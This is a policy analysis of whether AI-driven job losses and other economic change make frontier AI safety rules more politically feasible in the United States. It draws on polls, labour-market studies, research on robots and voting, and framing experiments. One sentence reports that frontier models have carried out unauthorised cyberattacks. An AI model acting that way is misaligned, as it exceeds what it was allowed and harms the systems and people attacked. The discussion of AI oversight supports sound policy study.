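# How AI-driven economic change affects the political feasibility of AI governance

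## The two questions and what political feasibility means

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and agreements through which governments, and to some degree companies, control artificial intelligence. Advanced AI governance is the part that covers the most capable systems and how companies develop, test and release them. It includes frontier safety rules, which are meant to prevent severe harm. These rules include tests before release, outside audits, mandatory incident reports and pauses in development.

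Hardly any of this is federal law in the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026, which relies largely on internal and external auditors. By early December, several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, some with backers in both parties, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

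Meanwhile AI is changing the economy, or people expect it to. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), published by Gallup, reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year, to 27%. In a separate survey of 3,152 adults in June, summarised in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), people were less optimistic than a year earlier about what AI will do for the economy, productivity and jobs.

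Two claims connect the economy to AI governance. The first, the shaping claim, is that economic change from near-term AI will alter what advanced AI governance is politically feasible. A version of this claim appeared in print before worries about jobs grew. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) recalls the writer Tom Wheeler's prediction that fast innovation and highly concentrated wealth would lead the public to demand oversight. Neither that argument nor the shaping claim depends on job loss, since the concentration of wealth is also an economic change.

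The second claim is that governments cannot decide advanced AI governance separately from economic policy. Two policies are separable when the best choice on one stays the same whatever a government chooses on the other.

### What the claims cover, and why one can hold without the other

Near-term economic change means the effects that AI has now, or will have within a few years, on jobs, wages, wealth, investment and electricity prices. One example is a firm that stops hiring junior programmers because software does their work. Another is a household electricity bill that rises because data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, draw on the same grid. The examples of AI governance are two of the proposals that AP lists: continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, and a legal duty to report incidents. Limits on building data centres belong partly to both fields. Their supporters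 are often concerned about water and power bills, but a strict enough limit would also slow the training of the most capable models.

Even if economic change shapes which AI rules can pass, it does not follow that a government has to settle those rules and its economic policy together, because the shaping claim is about economic *change* and separability is about economic *policy*. Suppose job losses bring into Congress a majority that wants to regulate AI companies, and an incident-reporting law passes that would have failed two years earlier. The shaping claim is then true. But the best content of that law (which incidents a company must report, to whom and how fast) may well be the same whether Congress responds to the job losses with wage insurance, a new tax or nothing.

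A long pause in development is harder to separate from economic policy because it would hold back investment. How long a country could sustain a pause depends on who bears the losses and what the government does for them. Governance would therefore be only partly separable, since a government could judge the reporting law on its merits but would have to plan a pause together with its economic policy. A subsidy for data centres that comes with safety conditions also ties governance to economic policy, even if voters have not yet noticed any change in the economy.

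Legislators often put economic and safety questions into one package whether or not the substance requires it. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework with proposals to keep electricity costs from surging, alongside proposals to protect children, respect intellectual property and prevent censorship. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their own proposals with the framework, but might find it hard to do so and still convince their constituents that the result covers every concern.

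### A definition of political feasibility

In ordinary speech, "politically feasible" means something like "likely to happen". The philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith sought a more exact notion in *Political Feasibility* (2012). They start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about, and treat feasibility as a relation between an agent, an action, an outcome and a historical context. They derive two tests from this, which the political theorist Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017).

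The first test is categorical. It is feasible for an agent X to bring about an outcome O by some action only if that action is compatible with every hard constraint. A hard constraint is one that nobody can breach anywhere, such as a law of physics. The second test is comparative and allows degrees. Outcome O₁ is more feasible for agent X than outcome O₂ is for agent Y when, given the soft constraints,

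P(O₁ | X tries) > P(O₂ | Y tries).

A soft constraint can be stronger or weaker depending on circumstances. Examples include party loyalty and a parliament's rules of procedure, which the parliament can change.

Most proposals for AI governance pass the categorical test, since no law of nature stops Congress from, for example, requiring audits. This report therefore relies on the comparative test for its working definition: the political feasibility of a measure is the probability that a government adopts it and keeps it in force if its supporters try, given who can block it.

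The words "if its supporters try" separate feasibility from likelihood. A measure that nobody has pushed may be unlikely and still quite feasible. Hamlin observes that this account may only shift the difficulty to classifying constraints and deciding what counts as trying. For example, AP describes Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the AI industry, and whether his hostility is a constraint or a failure to try depends on who the agent is. If the agent is the United States government as a whole, the president is part of it, and his refusal has no bearing on feasibility. If the agent is the coalition that wants the rule, his refusal is a soft but severe constraint on that coalition. The working definition takes the second reading, so feasibility can rise or fall when people outside the coalition change their minds, which is the kind of change the shaping claim predicts.

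Hamlin makes another point that bears on separability. Several actions may each be feasible alone but not together, because doing one uses up resources that another needs. Legislative time and political favours are limited, so a Congress that could pass either an audit law or a wage-insurance law might not be able to pass both in the same two years.

Feasibility is easily confused with desirability, popularity and technical workability. Desirability is whether a measure would be good. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Someone could support the ban but think it has no chance of passing, or oppose it but think it quite likely to pass after a disaster. Popularity is how many people favour a measure, and it is only loosely connected to feasibility, as the sections below discuss. Technical workability is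 whether a measure would do its job once in force. An audit law could pass easily and then produce audits that miss the danger. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

The definition also contains two probabilities, which are multiplied together: the chance that a government adopts the measure and the chance that the measure survives once adopted. Raising one can lower the other. President Joe Biden put guardrails on the federal government's own use of AI by executive order, which required only his signature, and Trump repealed the order the same way. A statute is much harder to pass and, for the same reasons, much harder to repeal. Economic change may affect either probability. If Congress passes a rule because it is worried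 about layoffs, the rule still has to survive the following year, when the debate may be about growth.

### Policy windows and veto points

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the best-known account of when governments take up a measure. Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and described three streams that run largely independently. In the first, officials come to recognise some condition as a problem because an indicator worsens or a crisis draws their attention. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often over years and before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, meaning elections, changes of administration and the national mood. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide and someone connects them.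 It closes quickly, as the problem drops from view or a new government arrives with other plans.

By this account, late 2026 is a partly open window for AI rules in the United States. The problem is recognised, since frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and company heads themselves warn of the dangers. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which creates a political opening. The proposals are less ready, because lawmakers disagree on whether federal rules should override the growing number of state laws, and the ideas vary widely. *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, the Swedish news service Omni's summary of a New York Times report, mentions independent monitoring of AI systems, limits on data centres and a ban on technology that lets AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. In the same report, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat,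 compares the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks.

Kingdon's scheme also suggests a reason for caution about the shaping claim. A jump in unemployment would count as a recognised problem, but the existing proposals for addressing it concern jobs and income. Frontier safety rules would benefit only if someone had already linked them to unemployment.

An open window gets a measure considered, but to become law the measure must also get past the veto points, the stages at which some person or group can stop it. In the American federal system these include committees, the floor of each chamber, the president and, after a law is passed, the courts. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators acting together can keep a bill from a final vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber, so a safety law that the president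 firmly opposes needs 67 senators rather than 60, along with 290 representatives, when everyone votes.

Economic measures are sometimes easier to pass. Congress can change taxes and spending through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, although the president can still veto the result. Income support for displaced workers could pass this way, but a duty to test models before release almost certainly could not, because provisions that affect the budget only incidentally generally do not qualify. An economic shock, and public anger about it, could therefore lead to payments for workers without any change to safety rules.

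### Why 80% support has not produced a law

Public support for AI rules has been broad for some time. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans and independents.

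The closest match from 2026 is a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Asked what regulation should put first, 80% said protecting the public and 19% said promoting innovation. The two 80% results do not establish a trend, because the May question did not ask voters to accept slower development in return. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll that did include a tradeoff, in which a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if America might lose its lead over China as a result.

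By September, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll by AP and the research organisation NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers.

The pattern extends beyond America. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed each respondent pairs of invented regulatory proposals that differed in their aim (safety or innovation), who would be in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. Lundgren and Tallberg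 judged the American approach to be furthest from what citizens want, including American citizens.

Laws have not followed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk systems and personal data all failed under the previous Democratic Senate majority, despite bipartisan support. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame Schumer, who held nine closed meetings on AI instead of public hearings, which might have built pressure.

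The polls above measure what voters think about an issue, but not its salience, which is how much weight they give it when they decide how to vote. In an invented example, 80% of voters favour a testing rule and 20% oppose it, and 3% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents would switch their vote over it. A politician who blocks the rule then risks 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 percentage points of the vote, while one who backs it risks 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, so the rule loses despite its majority support. If 6% of the supporters would switch instead, and nothing else changes, blocking the rule risks 4.8 points against 3 for backing it, and the rule wins even though no voter has changed their opinion of it.

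In general, the rule wins when *s* × *p* is larger than *o* × *q*, where *s* and *o* are the shares of voters for and against it, and *p* and *q* are the fractions of each group who would change their vote over it. With the numbers above, the rule wins once more than 3.75% of supporters would switch. Persuading more voters to support it could also be enough, since the rule would win at 84% support with the original switching rates. But the opponents who would change their vote over the rule are presumably the hardest to persuade. This arithmetic leaves out donations, advertising and the fact that a lost vote matters little in a safe seat, among other things, but it shows why a legislator might do nothing about a rule that 80% of voters support.

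Polls differ on how salient AI is to voters. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and its July 2026 results show 1% or less under "Advancement of computers/technology" in each of seven readings (Gallup 2026), though that heading may not include every answer about AI. When asked about it directly, more than half of voters in the November midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (cited by Hickok and Rotenberg). The open question probably understates the importance of an issue that few people rank first, while the direct question invites people to say yes. Neither poll measures how many people would actually switch, which is the number needed for the example.

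There is also some doubt about which party they would switch to. Labow reported that in the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue cannot use their votes to reward either party for it, however much they care about it.

Support also falls as questions become more specific. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54% wanted the government to write them, about as many as wanted companies to write a shared set. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so the 80% in its survey may include supporters of quite different laws. But when the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland presented 1,202 adults with five actual proposals from Congress, along with the argument that regulation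 may harm innovation, majorities in both parties favoured all five. The public therefore seems able to agree on specific proposals, which suggests that the lack of consensus is more in Congress than among voters.

### Four routes from the economy to the rules

The shaping claim is true only if economic change affects the people who control the veto points. It could do so in four ways.

The most familiar way economic change could affect political feasibility is through voters' demands. People who lose work or pay, or who fear they will, may blame AI and ask for rules. But they may blame something else, or they may blame AI and ask for income support, which does nothing about severe harm from advanced models. Opinion research gives mixed evidence on whether economic worries lead people to support regulation. Concern that AI will take jobs is especially pronounced among people who want the government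 to restrict AI, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Yet Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between a person's occupation and support for regulation. They take this to mean that worry about jobs has spread well beyond any one group, but the result is equally consistent with people supporting regulation for reasons that have little to do with their work.

The second route is company power, which may well make AI governance less feasible. As AI companies grow richer, they have more to spend on donations, lobbying and advertising, which gives them what political scientists call instrumental power. They also gain structural power, the influence they have because a government depends on their investment, even when nobody lobbies. AP reported that Trump regards the industry as an engine of the American stock market. A president with that view has a reason to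 resist safety rules before any company asks him to.

Timing is a separate route because frontier safety rules need to be in force before the arrival of systems that could do severe harm. Large job losses that come before those systems may create political pressure while the important choices are still open, but later losses will create it after those choices are settled. The delay between an economic shock and a statute also matters, and in the Senate it is often several years.

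The last route is public consent, meaning people's willingness to accept the burdens a policy places on them. It matters most for whether a measure lasts. A pause that slows growth depends on the patience of people who might have gained from that growth, and a strategy of rapid building depends on towns accepting data centres. Local acceptance is already scarce. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their local area, and 48% of all Americans strongly oppose one. Confidence in regulators is also low. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over that period, the figure rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency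 changed parties in between, so a good part of this distrust probably concerns the people in office more than the idea of regulation.

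## From lost jobs to political blame

Job losses can change AI governance through voters only if four things happen. AI has to change somebody's work. People have to notice the loss, or expect one. They have to blame AI or the companies that make it, rather than trade, immigration, the government or bad luck. And the blame has to change how they vote or what they demand. Commentary often skips the middle steps. GZERO Media's *How AI will roil politics even if it creates more jobs*, for example, predicts a fierce political backlash from people who lose work to AI, but offers no evidence about whom they would blame.

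The share of voters who change their vote is the product of several fractions, so one small fraction can greatly reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI costs 2% of voters a job or a job offer, that half of them blame AI, and that a fifth of those who blame it change their vote. Then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.2% of the electorate, would change their vote. Fear of such a loss could change more votes because many more people feel it. If 27% of voters feared a loss, the share Gallup found among American workers, the same fractions would give 2.7%. But someone who fears losing a job is presumably less likely to change their vote than someone who has lost one.

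### What has happened to employment so far

The American labour market as a whole shows no mass displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 4 December, put unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Unemployment also fell, from 2.9% to 2.4%, among people with at least a bachelor's degree, who are more likely than others to work in jobs that AI could do.

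These figures make the labour market look somewhat better than it is. About 120,000 fewer people had jobs than a year before, and unemployment fell only because the labour force shrank by about a million. This comparison is rough, since the Bureau adjusts its population estimates every January. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) explains that retirements and Trump's immigration crackdown have left fewer people competing for work. It also reports that layoffs are historically low and that AI is adding some jobs. Data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, which is partly why factories and construction firms have added almost 200,000 jobs this year.

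The best-known evidence of a loss concerns a much narrower group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at any time. They matched each job title to an occupation and sorted the occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model was estimated to be able to take over. Then they compared workers of the same age across groups.

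Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Newspaper readers could easily mistake this gap for a 19% fall. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 6% overall.

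The gap was 15% in July 2025, by the same measure. The headline figures in earlier editions of the study were 13% and then 16%, but those came from a statistical model that adjusts for events at each firm, so 13%, 16% and 19% do not form a trend. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, and little came from dismissals. The change was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it as an aid.

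Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe these facts without claiming that AI caused them. Their shorter summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), gives evidence for and against AI as the cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it began around the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do. The education result may mean that something other than AI is hurting young graduates. It may also be an effect of AI, because language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that graduates bring to a first job.

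Government data show a similar pattern and have similar problems. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds fewer early-career hires in industries more exposed to AI, beginning immediately after ChatGPT appeared. That timing casts some doubt on ChatGPT as the cause, since few firms could have reorganised their recruitment around a chatbot within months. The paper also finds some evidence that the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

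Remote work is the main rival explanation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises two recent papers reporting that remote work makes junior staff more expensive to train and that its spread slightly predates generative AI. Many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that a language model can partly do, so the two causes are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the gap persists when they control for remote work. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found some link between graduates' unemployment in 2026 and how far their occupations allow remote work.

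Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment rate also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. The data came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and covered June, July and August, when a new class of graduates was searching for work. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

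This result is compatible with the 19% gap. Unemployment includes only people who have no work and are looking for it, so a graduate who hoped to write software but works in a café is not counted. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York data showing that about 42% of recent graduates were underemployed, meaning they held jobs that do not usually require a degree, in the second quarter of 2026. But that share was already around 40% well before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about AI's effect.

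Researchers disagree about who is losing work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that employment fell among young workers without a degree in occupations exposed to AI. In the same occupations, more graduates were employed, but their unemployment rate also rose by 0.55 percentage points, which suggests more movement in and out of jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the increase. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which entry-level staff grew by 12% over two years at the firms that invested most in AI. But AI may not have caused the hiring, since growing firms can afford both more people and more software.

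Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a national study from Denmark that finds no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment, and a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. A politician who wanted to represent people who lost their jobs to AI would therefore have trouble identifying them.

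### Layoffs that employers blame on AI, and losses that people expect

The job losses that economists measure are different from the layoffs that employers attribute to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts by the reason the employer gives. This count can be too high, because investors would rather hear that a firm is automating than that it hired too many people. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that firms already blame AI for layoffs that have little to do with it. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out jobs that firms decided not to advertise, and most of the change that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found was in hiring.

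A decision not to hire is also harder for the public to see than a factory closure, which has a date, a list of names and a story in the local paper. WXXI News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications and had about 19 interviews without an offer. She thinks AI may be part of the reason, but she has no way to find out. In a ZipRecruiter survey this year, 47% of recent graduates said that AI had already affected hiring in their field. Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in the same article, is not convinced that AI is to blame.

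Any job losses may also be more visible at first than the gains. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), subtitled "Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation", separates firms that existed in 1978 from those that entered later in its historical data. If new firms create much of the new employment, people could spend years seeing AI remove jobs and hardly seeing it create any, even if it eventually creates more than it removes.

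Far more people expect job losses from AI than have suffered them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among respondents who had read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase the number. In a King's College London survey, 57% of the British public thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment (Computing, *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*).

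These majorities shrink when people answer in their own words. Battiston and colleagues also asked an open question about how automation and AI are shaping jobs, and classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. The other 30% amounted to "don't know". *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* similarly reports that about 37.5% of its respondents saw AI as bad for both workers and consumers, 33.5% saw it as a complement to workers' skills, and the rest were sceptical or very uncertain. The share of convinced pessimists may therefore be closer to 40% than to two thirds.

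Battiston and colleagues describe the pessimism as sociotropic, meaning that people worry about the country more than about themselves. Reading a gloomy political statement about AI did not make their respondents think their own jobs were at greater risk. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that occupation is a weak predictor of support for regulation. It also weakens any forecast based on the number of exposed workers and the assumption that they will be the ones who react.

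### Robots changed votes, but voters mostly blamed something else

Political scientists don't have a long record of elections in which AI displaced many workers, so they look to industrial robots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). A welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would look unexposed if the researchers went by his current occupation. So they used each person's age, sex, education and region to estimate which occupations that person would probably have had before robots spread. They combined those probabilities with a score for how easily machines could do each occupation and with how fast the country was installing robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right,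 even after the researchers controlled for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation.

Frey, Berger and Chen studied the same question in the United States in *Political Machinery* (2018). They compared local labour markets and found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher where robots had spread more, after controlling for trade, offshoring and other factors. They also estimated that if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so removing almost any factor that moved a few votes towards him would also have changed the result. Because the study compares places rather than individuals, it also cannot show that the people who lost work were the ones who switched their votes.

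Neither study's findings depend on voters having blamed robots. Trump campaigned against trade deals and immigration, and the European radical right mainly against immigration. Diana Mutz's *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (2021) is about Americans mistakenly blaming trade for jobs lost to automation. Automation therefore seems to have changed who held office without creating much demand for rules on automation. If AI followed the same path, economic change would affect which AI rules are feasible only through whatever views on AI the winning party happened to hold.

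Parties have so far done little to encourage voters to blame AI for lost jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches about AI and work became more common, but were still below 1% of the total in 2026. Contrary to what the robot studies would suggest, radical-right parties did not present AI as a threat to workers and joined the mainstream right in promoting it. The radical left was the main group describing AI as a threat.

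The radical right's choice may make electoral sense. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and others in which promises to protect workers were less effective when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring or immigration. *Causal Beliefs* reports that even people who think AI replaces workers favour limits on immigration as well as on AI, possibly because they see immigrants as more competition for a shrinking number of jobs.

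AI may well attract more blame for job losses than robots did. Few voters could name a company that makes welding robots, but hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot, and the heads of the companies that make chatbots talk publicly about job losses. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites a forecast by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that within five years half of junior office jobs could be gone and unemployment could reach 10–20%. Employers also name AI in layoff announcements. Voters may therefore make the opposite mistake this time and blame AI for jobs lost to remote work or high interest rates. That would support the shaping claim equally well, because voters act on what they believe caused the losses.

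The voting results may also not apply to AI because it affects different places and different people. American robots were concentrated in manufacturing regions, several of them in states that decide presidential elections, while junior office work is concentrated in large cities, where many seats are already safe for the Democrats. Robots mostly displaced men without degrees, whom the radical right could win over. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that women are more exposed to AI on average, and the workers now falling behind are in their early twenties, an age at which people vote less than their parents do.

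Exposure to AI is also harder to measure than exposure to robots. Anelli and his co-authors could count installed robots, but measures of AI exposure usually describe what a model could do in a job, whether or not anyone uses it there. The van driver's problem is also worse for new graduates. The Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, and a graduate who was never hired has no previous occupation. Researchers who want to know how these graduates vote will need a method like Anelli's that uses field of study instead of former occupation.

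### What experiments on AI and job loss have found

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults to test whether expecting AI to take jobs changes the policies people want. Some participants read nothing about timing, while the others read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that were given a date, the warnings did raise concern about technological unemployment, but they still had no effect on the policies people wanted.

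Oddly, only the warning with the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because readers found it more believable. If so, the result partly reflects credibility and may be out of date. To believe a warning about 2026 in March 2024, people had to expect an enormous change within two years. A warning about 2028 would be easier to take seriously given the systems of late 2026.

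Battiston and colleagues tested political messages instead of dates. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician: an optimistic one promising growth and new jobs from AI and automation, a pessimistic one warning of worse conditions and fewer jobs, or a balanced one combining the two. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view. So messages about job loss can shift opinion, at least within a single survey.

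The results for action were different. Respondents could support one of three real petitions on Change.org, and 45% of those who had read no statement said they were willing to. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points. The paper's main conclusion, that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, is based on these two effects. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what an angry campaign would say, had no significant effect. Only about 3% of the sample actually signed a petition.

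The shift in opinion did not last either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups. This suggests that a single burst of attention to AI and jobs would fade before a legislature could act on it. It does not show that a sustained campaign would fail, because reading one text once is weaker exposure than a year of news coverage.

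Seeing a machine do one's own work may have more effect than reading about other people's. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the core task of their own occupation. This did change support for restricting the technology. However, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found that trying generative AI made working-age British adults more positive about the technology and no more worried about their own prospects, yet also more supportive of progressive social policy. Policy demands can evidently grow without people first feeling a loss and blaming someone for it.

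Blame may also lead people to give up on politics. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analyzed survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaces more work than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged politically with technology. The survey cannot show which came first, since people who already distrust the political system may well expect AI to eliminate jobs.

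They therefore ran two experiments, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. People who read that AI replaces labour reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy than people who read that it creates labour, and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. The experiments compared a gloomy text with a hopeful one, so some of the difference may come from the hopeful text raising trust. Still, the result counts against the expectation that fear of job loss will produce a movement for AI rules, since frightened people may withdraw from politics instead. Granulo is more hopeful in LMU (2026), the university's account of the study, where he suggests that telling people democratic choices can still shape AI's future might change what they believe about it.

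### How much unemployment would be enough

Leicht thinks the economic shock could be quite small. In the ChinaTalk interview, he says a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment is realistic during a transition to AI, even one that ends in a more productive economy, and that the public would not tolerate such a transition for long. But his example is two or three years of unemployment at 8 or 9%, which is four or five points above today's 4%. It is much easier to argue that the public would not tolerate a rise that large.

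American unemployment rose slowly during the AI boom, from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.5% in November 2025. Each percentage point of the labour force is about 1.7 million people. The report in Hindustan Times attributes the weak hiring of 2025 to uncertainty over Trump's trade policies, and hardly anyone in Gallup's polls named technology as the country's most important problem. So a one-point rise in unemployment is not enough to make technology a top public concern if the rise is gradual and has another plausible cause.

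Even 8% unemployment might not be enough by itself. American unemployment stayed at or above that level from early 2009 until the late summer of 2012. Barack Obama was president for almost all of that period and then won re-election, and many voters blamed his predecessor. How voters explain a loss seems to matter more than its size, which is the same objection raised earlier about the robot studies.

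The interview includes a second threshold that does not depend on the unemployment rate. Jordan Schneider, the host, suggests that it would be enough for AI to hit one interest group, industry or region very quickly. Leicht agrees, and imagines a company that collapses, blames AI and puts 20,000 people out of work. That would raise national unemployment by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to show up in the published figure. But unlike the slow rise of 2023–2025, it would have a date, a list of victims and an employer who blamed AI.

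Leicht gives two reasons why such a story would spread. Politicians would have every incentive to repeat it, because it fits what they already say about tech oligarchs, coastal elites and chief executives close to the administration. The victims would also be unusually easy to identify with. He argues that the rest of the country has limited sympathy for a displaced 60-year-old steelworker, but many people have children, or know somebody, hoping that hard study will lead to a good office career. If he is right, the voters who would identify with the victims are a much larger and older group than the young workers in the payroll data, and they vote more.

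This second threshold is the more plausible of the two, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The experiments tested general warnings, which are a poor substitute for a mass layoff in a particular town. The speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied show that, at least until 2026, one large family of populist parties did not act on the incentive that Leicht describes. The losses that economists have measured so far are also very different from his example. The gap opened over three and a half years, through jobs that firms never advertised, and many of the young people affected found other work.

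## Which policies economic worry leads to

Most of what voters who lose work and blame AI could ask the government for would not affect the risk of severe harm from advanced models. The table lists five ways a government could respond when, for example, a firm replaces an accountant with software. It shows what each response would do for her and how it would affect the danger from a highly capable model, such as one that could help someone build a biological weapon.

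| Response | Example | For the accountant | For the danger from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Wage insurance, which pays part of the gap between her old wage and a lower new one | Replaces some of her income | No effect |
| Training | A paid course in another occupation | Helps if there is a job at the end of it | No effect |
| Enablement | Tax relief for firms that adopt AI | May create work elsewhere, but may also speed up losses like hers | Probably increases it, by bringing developers more money |
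| Deployment limits | A rule that a qualified person must prepare company accounts | Could bring her job back | Little effect, unless the limits are strict enough to slow development |
| Frontier safety rules | Compulsory tests before a model's release | Almost no effect | Reduces it, if the tests work |

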